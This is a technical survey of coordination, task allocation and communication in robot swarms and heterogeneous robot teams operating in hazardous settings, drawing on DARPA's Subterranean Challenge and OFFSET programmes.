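# Robot swarms and mixed robot teams in hazardous environments: coordination, command and human oversight

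## What are these robot teams, and why send them into dangerous places?

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work towards a shared goal. The group may have three members or three hundred, and they may be drones, boats, or machines on wheels, tracks or legs. Much of the research concerns places too dangerous for people, such as a collapsed mine, a damaged nuclear plant or a street in a city at war. A lone robot can get stuck or lose its radio link, and then the work stops. A group can search more ground and keep working after losing members, but it is harder to coordinate, and the person outside has far more to keep track of.

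### Swarms and heterogeneous teams

A robot swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of many robots with no central controller. Each robot senses what is near it, exchanges signals with its neighbours and follows local rules, and the group's behaviour arises from these interactions. The model comes from biology. Ants, bees and termites build nests, forage and form bridges although no individual directs the colony, as *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes. The design appeals to engineers because each robot deals only with its neighbours, so it has little more information to handle when the group grows.

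The same arrangement is awkward for the operator. A commander wants a result from the whole group, such as a search of one city block, while the designer writes rules for each robot. *CommandSwarm* (2026) attributes the difficulty of operating swarms to this gap between what the user intends and the low-level behaviour needed to achieve it.

A heterogeneous team is a group of robots that differ in body, sensors or abilities, so that not every robot can do every task. Such a team can also be a swarm, because "swarm" describes how a group is controlled, not which robots are in it. Many writers also use "swarm" for any large group of robots. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe a fleet of more than 250 air and ground robots as a swarm, but concede that "swarm robotics" in the research literature usually means identical robots with biologically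 inspired behaviour. They write that "multi-robot system" is the more accurate name for what they built.

### Who makes the decisions

Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish centralised, decentralised and hierarchical organisation. In a centralised system, one planner with a view of the whole team assigns each robot its task. It can weigh one robot's needs against another's to serve the common goal. But the planner must stay running, every robot must be able to communicate with it, and it needs enough computing power to solve the control problem for all of them, as *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) points out.

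In a decentralised system, each robot makes decisions using the information it has locally. The team no longer depends on a single planner and can grow more easily, but robots with different partial information still have to make compatible decisions. Karam and colleagues give the example of a warehouse, where robots that share a goal but no information may all set off for the same package, but can spread out if they announce their choices. Hierarchical systems split up the decision-making. A leader, which may be a person, sets the tasks, and the robots below carry them out.

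Few teams in the field fit one pattern cleanly. CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), for example, assigns vehicles centrally but leaves each one to plan its own route. A team under Raytheon BBN Technologies built this system of drones and small ground vehicles for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how the system carries out an order. One person, the swarm commander, picks a tactic in a virtual-reality display, such as the surveillance of a building. If the commander does not name the vehicles, a central program called the dispatcher picks the unassigned vehicles closest to the building that have the right equipment. Each vehicle then plans its route on board, and plans again if another vehicle blocks the way. The vehicles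 also depend on the dispatcher for one another's positions, which they receive over a cellular network, so CCAST is hardly a swarm by the strict definition.

Team CERBERUS, an international partnership of universities and companies, won DARPA's underground robot competition in 2021 with a mixed team of robots. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), its walking and flying robots located themselves and built their own maps on board, without needing contact with the base. Other software combined the maps. A single supervisor gave the robots high-level commands and also drove a wheeled rover manually.

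### From remote control to full autonomy

That rover was an example of the simplest arrangement, teleoperation, in which a person drives one robot directly from a distance. This has been the usual method in disasters. Operators used it at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) also cites the snake-like robots that went into the ruins after the 2017 earthquakes in Mexico. The paper adds that teleoperation places a heavy mental burden on the operator, especially where communication is poor.

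Their own system has four modes, which show what lies above it:

- In full manual mode the operator's commands move the robot directly.
- In smart joystick mode the operator gives a direction, and software steers the robot around obstacles and through narrow gaps.
- In waypoint mode the operator marks a destination, and the robot finds its way there.
- In exploration mode the robot searches an area without further instructions.

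From the waypoint mode upwards, the operator exercises supervisory control, setting goals and limits for robots that act on their own and stepping in when needed. In one variant, directed autonomy, the robots choose their own actions while a person assigns some tasks or marks priority areas. Team CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led competitor of CERBERUS, used roughly this approach. Its robots divided tasks among themselves through a market-like procedure, and Sriganesh and colleagues report that the team had to add manual tasks so that the operator could influence the division. Under full autonomy, nobody steps in during the mission.

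A robot's level of autonomy can change during a mission. An operator may let it explore for ten minutes, steer it through a difficult doorway with a joystick and then return it to autonomous control, while the other robots carry on exploring. The level of autonomy also doesn't determine who coordinates the team, since a fully autonomous team can still obey a central planner.

### What a hazardous environment does to robots

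Nobody can pick up a robot that falls over underground or under fire, as someone would in a laboratory. DARPA reproduced this condition in its Subterranean Challenge by barring every team member from the course. A crew could repair a robot only if it returned to the entrance by itself. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) told teams to plan for losses from obstacles, moving walls, broken communications and empty batteries, and asked for cheap designs that could tolerate those losses. CCAST took the same approach outdoors, with vehicles that Brown and Adams list at about $750 to $3,900 each.

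Positioning also fails underground, where satellite signals do not reach. A robot there must estimate its position from its own sensors, and in a dark passage with few distinctive features the error grows as the run goes on. There may be no map to correct it against. DARPA's courses also contained moving barriers and falling debris, so even a map made half an hour earlier could be wrong. In the open, satellite positioning works, but not always well enough for small machines packed closely together. CCAST's vehicles had position errors of up to 5 metres, more than ten times the length of its largest ground robot. Its crew therefore kept all vehicles 5 metres apart in the launch area, which DARPA had deliberately made small. This caused crowding, and drones that had to hover while they looked for a free path used up their batteries.

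Rock, walls and buildings also block radio. Team CoSTAR, another competitor in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, wrote in *NeBula* (2021) that contact between operator and robots was typically possible only near the course entrance. In the mock towns where CCAST operated, a building or a line of trees between a vehicle and the cellular base station could cut it off. This matters most at the lower levels of autonomy, because teleoperation needs a continuous link. DARPA allowed teleoperation in the Subterranean Challenge but warned that driving individual robots by hand was unlikely to be a viable strategy. Robots in such places need autonomy partly to reduce the operator's workload, but more urgently because they will often be out of contact with the operator.

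Dust, smoke, fog, water and darkness degrade cameras and laser scanners, and a robot that acts on a bad reading may walk off a ledge. CERBERUS dealt with this by using a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that is trained from data or simulated trials instead of written by hand. Tranzatto and colleagues trained the walking controller in simulation on randomly generated terrain, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. They varied the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, and added disturbances, so that the controller would not rely on its terrain map when the map became unreliable. A single controller handled every part of the competition course, including stairs.

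### Why the bodies differ

No single machine suits all of this terrain. CERBERUS's smallest drone measured 38 by 38 by 24 centimetres and weighed about 1.5 kilograms, so it could fly up vertical shafts and through very narrow passages. It could stay in the air for ten minutes at most, while a competition run lasted an hour. The team's four-legged robots weighed 55 kilograms with their equipment, climbed stairs and could walk for 80 minutes, but they could not follow the drone up a shaft. A larger drone could fly for 22 minutes, but it never left the staging area in the final because the passages were too tight for it.

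Machines of the same type can also carry different equipment. CERBERUS equipped some of its walking robots as "Explorers", with more sensors for finding objects, and others as "Carriers", which had fewer of them so that each could carry four radio relays and drop them along the way. The hand-driven rover pulled a 300-metre optical cable to extend the network further in. In CCAST, the simplest surveillance of a building took five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

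According to an analysis of the underground final cited by Sriganesh and colleagues, this variety was crucial to team performance. The drawback is that specialised robots cannot all stand in for one another. A team that loses a Carrier early also loses the relays on its back, and may therefore lose contact with robots further in. Karam and colleagues add that a mixed team gains a new ability only when the task requires what its members can do in combination.

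### Two test programmes

Much of the evidence on such teams comes from two DARPA programmes that ended in 2021. The Subterranean Challenge (SubT) was a competition in mapping and searching unknown underground spaces, with mine rescue, earthquakes and military reconnaissance in mind. It held a contest in tunnels in August 2019 and one in urban underground structures in February 2020. DARPA cancelled the physical contest in natural caves because of COVID-19, then combined all three settings in the final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, from 21 to 24 September 2021. Eight teams entered physical robots, according to DARPA (2021); others competed in simulation.

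In the deciding run, a team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins representing survivors, mobile phones, backpacks and a gas-filled room. A team earned a point for each report that gave the correct type of object and a position within 5 metres of the true one. To discourage guessing, DARPA limited the number of reports. The limit was 45 in the May 2021 rules, but *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), an account of Team MARBLE's entry, gives it as 40. Teams could bring any number of robots of any size.

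Only one person, the Human Supervisor, could command the robots on the course and see the data they sent back. A pit crew of up to four launched the robots, repaired them and changed their batteries. The crew could see battery levels and network status but not maps or detected objects. But they could talk freely with the supervisor, and Team Explorer used human helpers to remind its operator of tasks that were due. The "one supervisor" in the SubT results therefore did not always work without help.

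OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to give small infantry units large groups of air and ground robots for operations in cities. DARPA engaged two companies to build complete systems: Raytheon BBN Technologies, with CCAST, and Northrop Grumman, with the fleet that Taranta and colleagues describe. Field experiments took place at military training sites, mostly mock towns. Chung (2021), in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, set out the planned steps:

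| Mission | Robots | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an urban objective | 50 | about 2 city blocks | 15–30 minutes |
| Raid an urban area | 100 | about 4 city blocks | 1–2 hours |
| Seize key urban terrain | 250 | about 8 city blocks | 4–6 hours |

The robots looked for printed codes that stood for building entrances, explosives, enemy fighters or useful information. Some codes could "neutralise" a robot, which then returned to the launch area and waited for a mobile medic to revive it. OFFSET tested the robots with real buildings, radio shadows and crowding, but against a simulated enemy.

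The figure of 250 was a target. For the last experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, CCAST's whole fleet had 183 vehicles, and Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The OFFSET researchers also measured the workload that controlling so many robots places on the person in charge.

### Coordination, command and oversight

Both programmes ran into the same three problems. The first is coordination, because the robots have to divide the work and share what they find while links fail and members drop out. The second is command, because one person at the base, with limited attention, has to direct dozens of machines towards a single goal. The third is that it is not obvious that this person always helps. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared SubT-style missions with and without an operator.

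Oversight means that someone can notice when the team is doing the wrong thing and stop it. DARPA required every SubT team to have a wireless emergency stop that could halt all its robots in communication range within 60 seconds. A robot that had gone deeper into the course, beyond that range, would not have received the order.

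## How do the robots decide which of them does what?

Coordination begins with task allocation, which means deciding which robot does which task, and when. An operator can do this by hand for three robots, but software has to do most of it for thirty robots in a building where new tasks keep turning up. Engineers can write a rule for the software to follow, such as an auction in which the robots bid for tasks, or they can train a neural network to choose. Auctions have worked in the field. Learned allocation has beaten written rules in several recent simulations, but it has hardly any record on real robots.

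### The allocation problem

Liu, Neville and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Optimizing the Efficacy of Spatio-Temporal Task Allocation*, state the problem in a form that suits mixed teams. They describe each robot by a list of traits, such as speed, payload or water capacity, with a zero for anything it lacks. The lists form a table Q with one row per robot. An allocation is a second table, A, with one row per task and one column per robot. An entry is 1 if the robot works on the task and 0 if it does not. The product

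Y = AQ

then gives the combined abilities that each task receives. If two robots with payloads of 5 and 10 kilograms go to the same task, its row in Y shows a payload of 15. Some tasks must wait for others, since nobody can start repairs before the fire is out, and the whole plan has to fit within a time budget.

Task assignment can also account for deadlines. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026) give each task an earliest start, a desired completion time and a latest completion time, and list which types of robot can do it. Finishing after the desired time carries a penalty equal to the delay, and missing the latest time carries a large fixed penalty.

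The objective is the quantity that the allocation should minimise or maximise. Garces and colleagues minimise total delay, while Liu and colleagues maximise the quality of the work within the time budget. Many others minimise the makespan, the time until the team finishes its last task. Minimising makespan gives a rescue team no reason to reach the most badly injured survivor first, because any order that ends at the same time scores the same.

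Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić proposed a classification in 2004 that researchers still use. It rests on three distinctions:

- A robot may handle one task at a time (ST, for single-task) or several (MT, multi-task).
- A task may need one robot (SR, single-robot) or several (MR, multi-robot).
- The team may settle only what each robot does next (IA, instantaneous assignment) or plan a schedule (TA, time-extended assignment).

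Sending five robots to search five separate rooms is an ST-SR-IA problem (single-task robots, single-robot tasks, instantaneous assignment). Lifting a beam off a survivor takes several robots at once. If those robots have other jobs before and after the lift, the problem becomes ST-MR-TA (single-task robots, multi-robot tasks, time-extended assignment). The robots must then arrive together, so one late robot delays the rest.

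The number of possible plans grows very quickly as tasks and robots are added. There are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign 16 tasks to 4 robots. A fifth robot raises that to about 153 billion. If the order in which each robot does its tasks also counts, even four robots have about 20 quadrillion possible plans. The robots' abilities and the tasks' deadlines rule out many of these, but a planner still has to find a good one among the rest. *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that search for the best plan can take hundreds of seconds on large problems. By then, a passage may have closed or a robot may have dropped out.

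### Auctions

The obvious shortcut is to hand out tasks one at a time and always accept the cheapest offer. Suppose that two robots must take one task each, and that they need the following times in minutes:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 5 | 12 |

The lowest offer is robot 1's 4 minutes for task A. Accepting it leaves task B to robot 2, which needs 12 minutes, for a total of 16. If robot 1 takes B and robot 2 takes A, each needs 5 minutes and the total is 10. The shortcut assigned robot 1, the only robot that could do B quickly, to a task that robot 2 could do almost as fast.

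The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, always finds the one-to-one matching of robots to tasks with the least total time, which here is 10 minutes. But it needs every robot's task times in one place, and it does not plan sequences of tasks.

Team CSIRO Data61 used an auction without a central auctioneer in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, where it tied with CERBERUS on 23 points and came second on a tie-break. It had two legged and two tracked ground robots. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, describe how they divided the work, using a method called the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA):

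1. Each robot draws up its own tasks. It searches the team's shared map for frontiers, the edges between passable ground and unknown space, and groups neighbouring frontiers into one exploration task.
2. The robot puts a value on each task. A task with reward c that it expects to finish at time t is worth λ^t × c, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, so the value shrinks the longer the task takes.
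3. It builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks it intends to do. It tries a new task at each position in the list and keeps the best position. Its bid is the amount by which the task raises the value of the whole bundle.
4. The robots exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task. A robot that loses moves on to the next-best task in its bundle, as *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) explains.
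5. Each robot starts on its first task, and the bidding continues as new frontiers appear.

Bundles let a robot plan ahead, but the auction still awards tasks greedily, which can lower the total value. In the two-robot example, suppose each task carries a reward of 10 and loses a tenth of its remaining value every minute. Robot 1 bids 6.6 for task A, robot 2 bids 5.9, and robot 1 wins. If robot 1 could then go on to B and finish it at minute 9, it would bid 3.9 for B against robot 2's 2.8 and win again. Robot 1 would then have both tasks, for a total value of 10.4. Sending robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A would have been worth 11.8.

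CSIRO's engineers added rules to spread the robots out. They set the length of exploration tasks so that two would never fit into one bundle. They also penalised a robot for sharing part of its route back to the base with another robot, which encouraged each to take a different branch of the tunnels. Each robot drew up its own task list, so two robots could list the same frontier under different names. The software therefore treated nearby tasks as one, and a robot had to outbid the other to go there.

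The auction also accounted for differences in the robots' hardware. When the operator asked for a radio relay at a particular location, any robot with a relay left could bid, but only the tracked robots carried them. No central planner ran the auction, so robots that had lost contact with the base could keep bidding among themselves.

Auctions work less well for joint tasks. To bid, a robot must know what its own contribution is worth, and Liu and colleagues point out that this is hard to define when several robots have to work together. If a beam takes three robots to lift, one robot alone contributes nothing. Designers usually split such a task into single-robot parts, but to do so they must know in advance what each robot will do.

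### Learned allocation

A learned policy replaces the bidding rule with a neural network. During training, the network allocates tasks in thousands of simulated missions, and an algorithm adjusts it so that choices from successful missions become more likely. Once trained, the network computes an allocation from the current situation without searching through alternatives.

Lin and colleagues trained a system to divide tasks among teams of robot boats in storms. The storms slow the boats and interrupt their radios, and no boat knows where conditions are worst. Some tasks need one boat with the right sensor, some need a group with the right mix of abilities, and others involve carrying something from one place to another.

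A boat that is ready for a new task starts with numbers describing itself, the boats it can receive messages from and every open task. For each task, these include its position, the abilities it needs, the abilities the assigned boats still lack, and the estimated travel time. The time estimates assume calm water, so they are often wrong in a storm. The neural network therefore multiplies each number by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which can reduce the influence of unreliable ones.

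It then combines the features through attention, which compares one item with all the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The network does this first among the boats, so that each boat's features also reflect what the rest of the team is doing, and then between the boat and the tasks. It outputs a probability for each task, and the boat takes the most probable one. Because a weighted average works for any number of items, the same network can serve a team of 12 or 100.

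Graph networks do a similar job when the relations between items matter. They represent items as nodes joined by links, and each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. Lee and Ornik built one in *Coordination of Heterogeneous Teams with Uncertain Task Requirements* (2026) for missions in which the team knows where the tasks are, but a scout must get within sight of each task to learn which abilities it needs. Their graph has nodes for robots, tasks, abilities and possible actions. The links carry travel times, show which robot has which ability, and give the probability that an unseen task will need a given ability.

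A robot in this system can carry out a task, observe an unknown one, wait where it is, or "stage", which means moving close to an unknown task to be ready when a scout identifies it. When Lee and Ornik removed staging, the average mission on the training map went from 1.43 to 1.74 times as long as the best possible plan made with every requirement known from the start.

### Rewards and training

Nobody tells these networks which individual choices are right. Designers write a reward, a formula that scores the mission, and the training algorithm does the rest. Lee and Ornik use

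R = −(M/M* − 1) − pI,

where M is the team's makespan, M* is the makespan of the all-knowing planner, I is the number of unfinished tasks and p is a penalty for each. A team that finishes everything in 15 minutes, when the all-knowing planner would need 10, scores −0.5. Lin and colleagues subtract the length of the mission, a charge for every unfinished task and a charge for finished ones. For sensing and group tasks that last charge rises with the total ability of the boats assigned, which discourages sending five boats to do the work of two.

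After a mission, the algorithm compares the mission's reward with an average. It then raises the probability of every choice the robots made if the reward was above average, and lowers it if the reward was below. This method is crude, because a good mission may contain many poor choices, and a robot that chose well may have had teammates that chose badly.

Central training with local execution reduces this difficulty. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, use it for simulated teams of robots and human operators. During training, a second network, the critic, has access to the full state of the simulator, including every robot, operator and task and the messages still in transit. It estimates how well the mission will go from that state, which gives a better measure of whether a choice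 helped. The robots' own network receives only a robot's sensor readings, the messages that have reached it and the age of each report. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each robot chooses using local information.

The robots' reward is the value of each completed task, discounted for lateness, minus small penalties for open tasks and conflicting assignments. The reward includes nothing for communication itself, so the robots learn to ask an operator for an update only when doing so tends to improve the mission.

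### How well learned allocation performs

All three policies have outperformed written rules, but only in simulation:

| Study | Largest test | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 100 boats, 400 tasks | Two greedy rules, CBBA auction, Hungarian algorithm | Shortest average makespan in all 18 settings, by about 5 to 16% over the best rival |
| Lee and Ornik | 8 robots, 14 tasks, in a building unlike the training map | Two planners with optimal scouting routes | Makespan ratio 12.4% lower than the better rival's |
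| Yuan and colleagues | 16 robots, 6 operators, 112 tasks | One greedy rule, four learned methods | About 10 percentage points more of the mission's value than the best rival |

Only Lin and colleagues compared their policy with an auction, CBBA, and the policy finished 14 to 24% sooner. They attribute part of the auction's slower finish to the storms, since CBBA needs several rounds of messages to assign tasks. The policy's lead over the best rival was less certain in the largest tests. With 100 boats and 400 tasks, half of them sensing jobs, it averaged 87 time steps against 91 for a central greedy rule. Results varied by about 25 steps between runs, so a gap of four over 100 runs could be chance. Yuan and colleagues' policy did worse than one of the other learned methods in the smallest scenario, which had four robots.

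There is much less evidence from real robots. In *NeuroMesh*, Zhou, Shetye and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network to imitate the Hungarian algorithm and tested it outdoors with five robots, each of which had to choose a different goal. The robots exchanged short messages and chose without a central planner. They covered 87 to 94% of the goals, depending on the size of the messages. When they covered all five, the total cost was within 0.05% of the best possible.

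Zhou and colleagues say these figures come from 20 runs. But 20 runs with five goals each make 100 goals, which cannot produce a figure such as 87.12%, so it is unclear how many of the underlying trials took place outdoors. The experiment shows that a learned allocator can run on physical robots, but it was a small test with known goals and far less demanding than a collapsed building.

### Speed and lost guarantees

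Speed is one of the main arguments for learning. On the indoor map, Lee and Ornik's learned planner took 1.18 seconds per decision, while the two planners it was compared with took 32 and 56 seconds. On small problems, one of those two was faster than the learned planner. Both search through combinations of tasks, which an auction does not do, and CSIRO's robots held their auctions during the competition. These results therefore show that learning has a clear speed advantage over exhaustive planning, but not that it has one over auctions.

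A learned policy lacks the proven guarantees of some conventional algorithms. The Hungarian algorithm, for example, never sends two robots to the same goal. Zhou and colleagues' network, which imitates that algorithm, still left 6 to 13% of goals uncovered. In a search for survivors, this could mean that two robots search the same room while another room goes unsearched.

Designers can restore some of these assurances with explicit checks. Lee and Ornik block any pairing of a robot with a task it cannot do, and Yuan and colleagues add a separate mechanism that prevents two robots from being assigned the same task. Such checks cannot ensure that the permitted assignments are good.

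### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it is used in. In allocation, the shift may be a new kind of building, a larger team or a sudden rush of tasks. Learned policies can tolerate some of this. Lin and colleagues trained theirs with at most 30 boats and 150 tasks, and it still had the lowest average with 100 boats and 400 tasks. But the storms in those tests came from the same simulator as the training storms.

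Lee and Ornik changed more between training and testing. They trained a policy on a hilly outdoor map with up to six robots, then tested it without further training in a large building with eight. Missions in the building took 1.90 times as long as the all-knowing planner's, compared with 1.43 times on the training map. The competing methods also did worse in the building, so part of the increase reflects a harder problem, and the learned policy still outperformed them on average. This result is encouraging, but it rests on nine test problems in a simulation that assumed perfect communication.

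Learned policies can also perform worse on real robots than in simulation. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy to steer three robots to their destinations without collisions. It succeeded in 80% of simulated runs but only 60% of real ones, even with corrections to the robots' turning speeds. CSIRO's team tested a learned method for driving through narrow gaps, which worked 93% of the time in simulation and 73% on robots. The team chose a hand-written planner for the final because they expected an unfamiliar course. The tunnels were far narrower than any the robots had met before, and Kottege and colleagues report that the hand-written planner coped well.

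These two policies controlled movement, not allocation. CERBERUS's walking controller, which was trained on widely varied terrain, did cope with the same course. How well a policy copes depends on how much of the real variety its training covers. That coverage is harder to ensure for allocation, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a disaster may unfold.

Garces and colleagues take a more cautious approach, using learning to forecast which tasks will arrive but leaving the allocation to a planner. For each robot that is about to become free, the planner considers up to 20 assignments and the option of waiting, and tests each against 20 simulated versions of the next hour. It gives robots only tasks that have arrived, and uses forecast tasks only to estimate the drawbacks an assignment might have later. Every five minutes it compares its forecasts with what happened and gives less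 weight to those that were wrong. It can also reassign tasks that no robot has started.

The test used real requests from four hospital floors in Boston, with nine simulated robots that took vital signs or delivered medicines. Urgent tasks arrive unpredictably on a hospital ward, as they do at a disaster site. In the busiest weeks, the median daily average wait was about 5% shorter than under any of seven rival methods, and the longest waits were about 10% shorter. In quieter weeks, the average wait was about 2% shorter.

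In busy weeks, most of the benefit of adaptation came from reassigning jobs that had not been started. The average wait was 49.3 seconds with neither corrective measure, 49.4 when only bad forecasts were given less weight, 46.8 when only unstarted jobs were reassigned, and 46.0 with both. For a team facing conditions that nobody predicted, being able to change its plans may help more than a better estimate of how wrong the forecast was. Each decision took about two minutes of computing, which was acceptable in the hospital test, where requests came in five minutes before they were due, but would be slow in a fire.

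### Rewards that leave something out

Reward mis-specification occurs when the formula that a system maximises differs from what people want. It can happen without learned allocation, as it did in CSIRO's auction. The engineers tried basing the reward for a frontier on how much new space a robot might see from it. This drew robots towards large open areas and away from narrow tunnels and tight doorways, which were often the places that mattered. Kottege and colleagues call the method "counter-productive". The team instead gave every exploration task the same reward, so that robots chose by travel cost alone. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), an earlier account of the same system, had described tuning the rewards as "a challenging problem".

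Learning makes this problem harder to notice and correct, though it does not create it. In an auction, an engineer who sees a robot turn away from a doorway can look up the two bids and change the number responsible. In a learned policy, the reward has shaped the whole network, so changing the reward requires retraining. An omission from the reward may also go unnoticed until the mission. For example, Lin and colleagues' reward leaves out energy use, so training does not reward their boats for saving battery power.

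Liu and colleagues address a related difficulty: people are poor at stating what a task requires. Even an expert may struggle to say how much pumping capacity a given fire needs, or how much worse a slightly smaller team would do. Their system learns this from trials with different groups of robots, then uses a conventional search to find the allocation. Because the search remains explicit, they could derive a limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one. They tested the method in numerical simulations and a rescue simulator. Someone must still choose the right measure of performance, but no longer has to guess how the robots' abilities affect it.

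### Assignments that nobody can explain

An operator who doubts an assignment needs to know the reason for it, and an auction gives a reason they can check. For example, robot 2 may be going to the left tunnel because it can get there four minutes sooner than robot 1. If the operator knows something that the bids leave out, such as a report of voices in the right tunnel, they can raise the priority of that area, as CSIRO's interface allowed.

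A learned policy supplies scores but no reasons for them. Lee and Ornik describe a decision in which two robots were both close to a known task and able to do it, but only one of them could also scout. The network gave the task to the robot that could not scout and sent the other to look at an unknown task nearby. The division is sensible and matches the scores, but the researchers worked out the reason for it themselves by looking at the map. When an assignment looks wrong, the scores do not show whether it reflects something the operator missed or is a mistake. The operator can overrule the assignment but cannot correct the scoring behind it during the mission, and training Lee and Ornik's policy took about eight hours.

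## How do the robots share information, and what happens when a link or a message fails?

Auctions among robots and learned policies that use teammates' reports both depend on messages arriving. In the Subterranean Challenge, rock and concrete cut robots off for minutes at a time, so the teams had to decide what to send first, how to extend the radio network and what a robot should do when it got no reply. False messages are harder to handle than missing ones, because the robot that receives one may have no indication that it is wrong.

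### What the robots send

Robots in a team exchange positions, maps, task bids, reports of objects they have found and orders from the operator. These messages differ greatly in size. In *Autonomous Multi-robot Exploration with Ground Vehicles in DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals*, Bayer, Čížek and Faigl describe how Team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, from universities in Prague and Quebec, coordinated its ground robots with messages of only 35 bytes. One byte holds the message type, one the sender, four the time, four the robot's status and 25 the content, such as a destination.

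Maps require sending far more data. Each CSIRO robot produced a new piece of map every five seconds, and *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* reports an average piece size of 168.8 kilobytes in the urban contest. That is nearly 5,000 times the size of a CTU-CRAS-NORLAB message, even though CSIRO sent features extracted from the laser scans instead of the scans themselves. Each robot sent every piece to all the others, so traffic grew with each robot that joined.

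When a link cannot carry everything, something has to wait. Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *ACHORD*, explain how Team CoSTAR sorted its messages by what they needed from the network:

- Time-sensitive messages, such as the positions of two robots about to collide, must arrive at once. If one gets lost, the robot does not repeat it, because the position is already out of date.
- Mission-critical messages, such as the discovery of a survivor, must arrive even if they arrive late. The sender keeps each one until the receiver confirms it.
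- Key data, such as pieces of map, must arrive complete and in the right order, but have no deadline.

Team MARBLE gave each type of message a priority number, so that reports of objects went ahead of maps. In the final, the team used spare network capacity to send the supervisor one picture per second from each of its legged robots. These pictures made up 51.6 of the 125.2 megabytes that crossed the network during the run, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*. The supervisor used them to score five objects that the robots' detectors had missed. *Resilient and Modular Subterranean Exploration* (Scherer, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes Team Explorer's system, which regulates traffic between robots so that it degrades gracefully as a link loses capacity.

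### From a base station to a mesh

The simplest network has one hub, the base station at the entrance. CSIRO's early software worked this way, with a gateway program at the base that connected every pair of robots. Two robots side by side in a tunnel could not exchange data unless both could reach the entrance. A central network is also a single point of failure, and OFFSET's failed during a field experiment on 17 November 2021.

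In a mesh network, each radio also passes on messages for the others. A robot far inside can reach the base through two or three teammates, and two robots near each other can exchange messages directly. Because the routes change as the robots move, MARBLE chose software that keeps several routes open at once, so that robots reconnect faster when one breaks.

CSIRO's first relays received and forwarded messages in the same frequency band, which halved the bandwidth at every hop, leaving only a sixteenth after four hops. The team tried building a relay with three radios on different frequencies, but the transmitting radios overwhelmed the receiving ones. It then bought commercial mesh radios and, more importantly, made its robots better able to work without a link.

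CTU-CRAS-NORLAB ran two networks in parallel. One carried more than 100 kilobytes per second, enough for photographs, but its modules were large, cost thousands of dollars each and had to be configured in advance for a fixed number of units. The other carried less than 100 bytes per second from each robot, through modules small and cheap enough to leave behind in a tunnel. The operator sent orders over both networks. Because their delays differed, an old order could arrive after a newer one, so each robot followed only the most recent order.

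### Relays dropped along the way

A team can extend its mesh by leaving radios behind as it advances. Tranzatto and colleagues describe how the CERBERUS "Carriers" did it: the robot tilted its body and switched off an electromagnet, and a relay slid down two carbon-fibre tubes and landed upright. The supervisor chose the places. CoSTAR left the choice to the robots, using the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the strength of a radio signal with the background noise. The most data that a link can carry per second is

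C = B log₂(1 + SNR),

where B is the width of the frequency band. At 20 decibels the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and the logarithm is 6.7. At 10 decibels the signal is ten times as strong and the logarithm is 3.5, so the link can carry about half as much.

The ratio falls quickly with distance. Saboia and colleagues fitted a standard formula to their measurements and found that signal loss grew by 38.3 × log₁₀(distance), so doubling the distance added 11.5 decibels of loss, compared with 6 in open space. The weakest link limits a route through several radios, so each robot monitored the weakest link between itself and the base. When that link fell below a set limit, the robot looked for flat, dry ground, preferably at a junction, and dropped a relay. It could first back up to a spot with better reception. It also marked the planned drop on the shared map so that a teammate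 would not drop a second relay in an area the first already covered.

Relays can jam in the dispenser or break off the robot. CoSTAR's dispenser could detect a jammed relay and trigger another drop, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) reports that in the 2020 urban contest, one of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's robots turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all its relays. The relays stuck out at the back, and the engineers had not added them to the model of the robot's shape that its software used to avoid collisions. In another run, the operator used a joystick to drive a robot with a faulty position estimate onto the course and parked it there as a relay.

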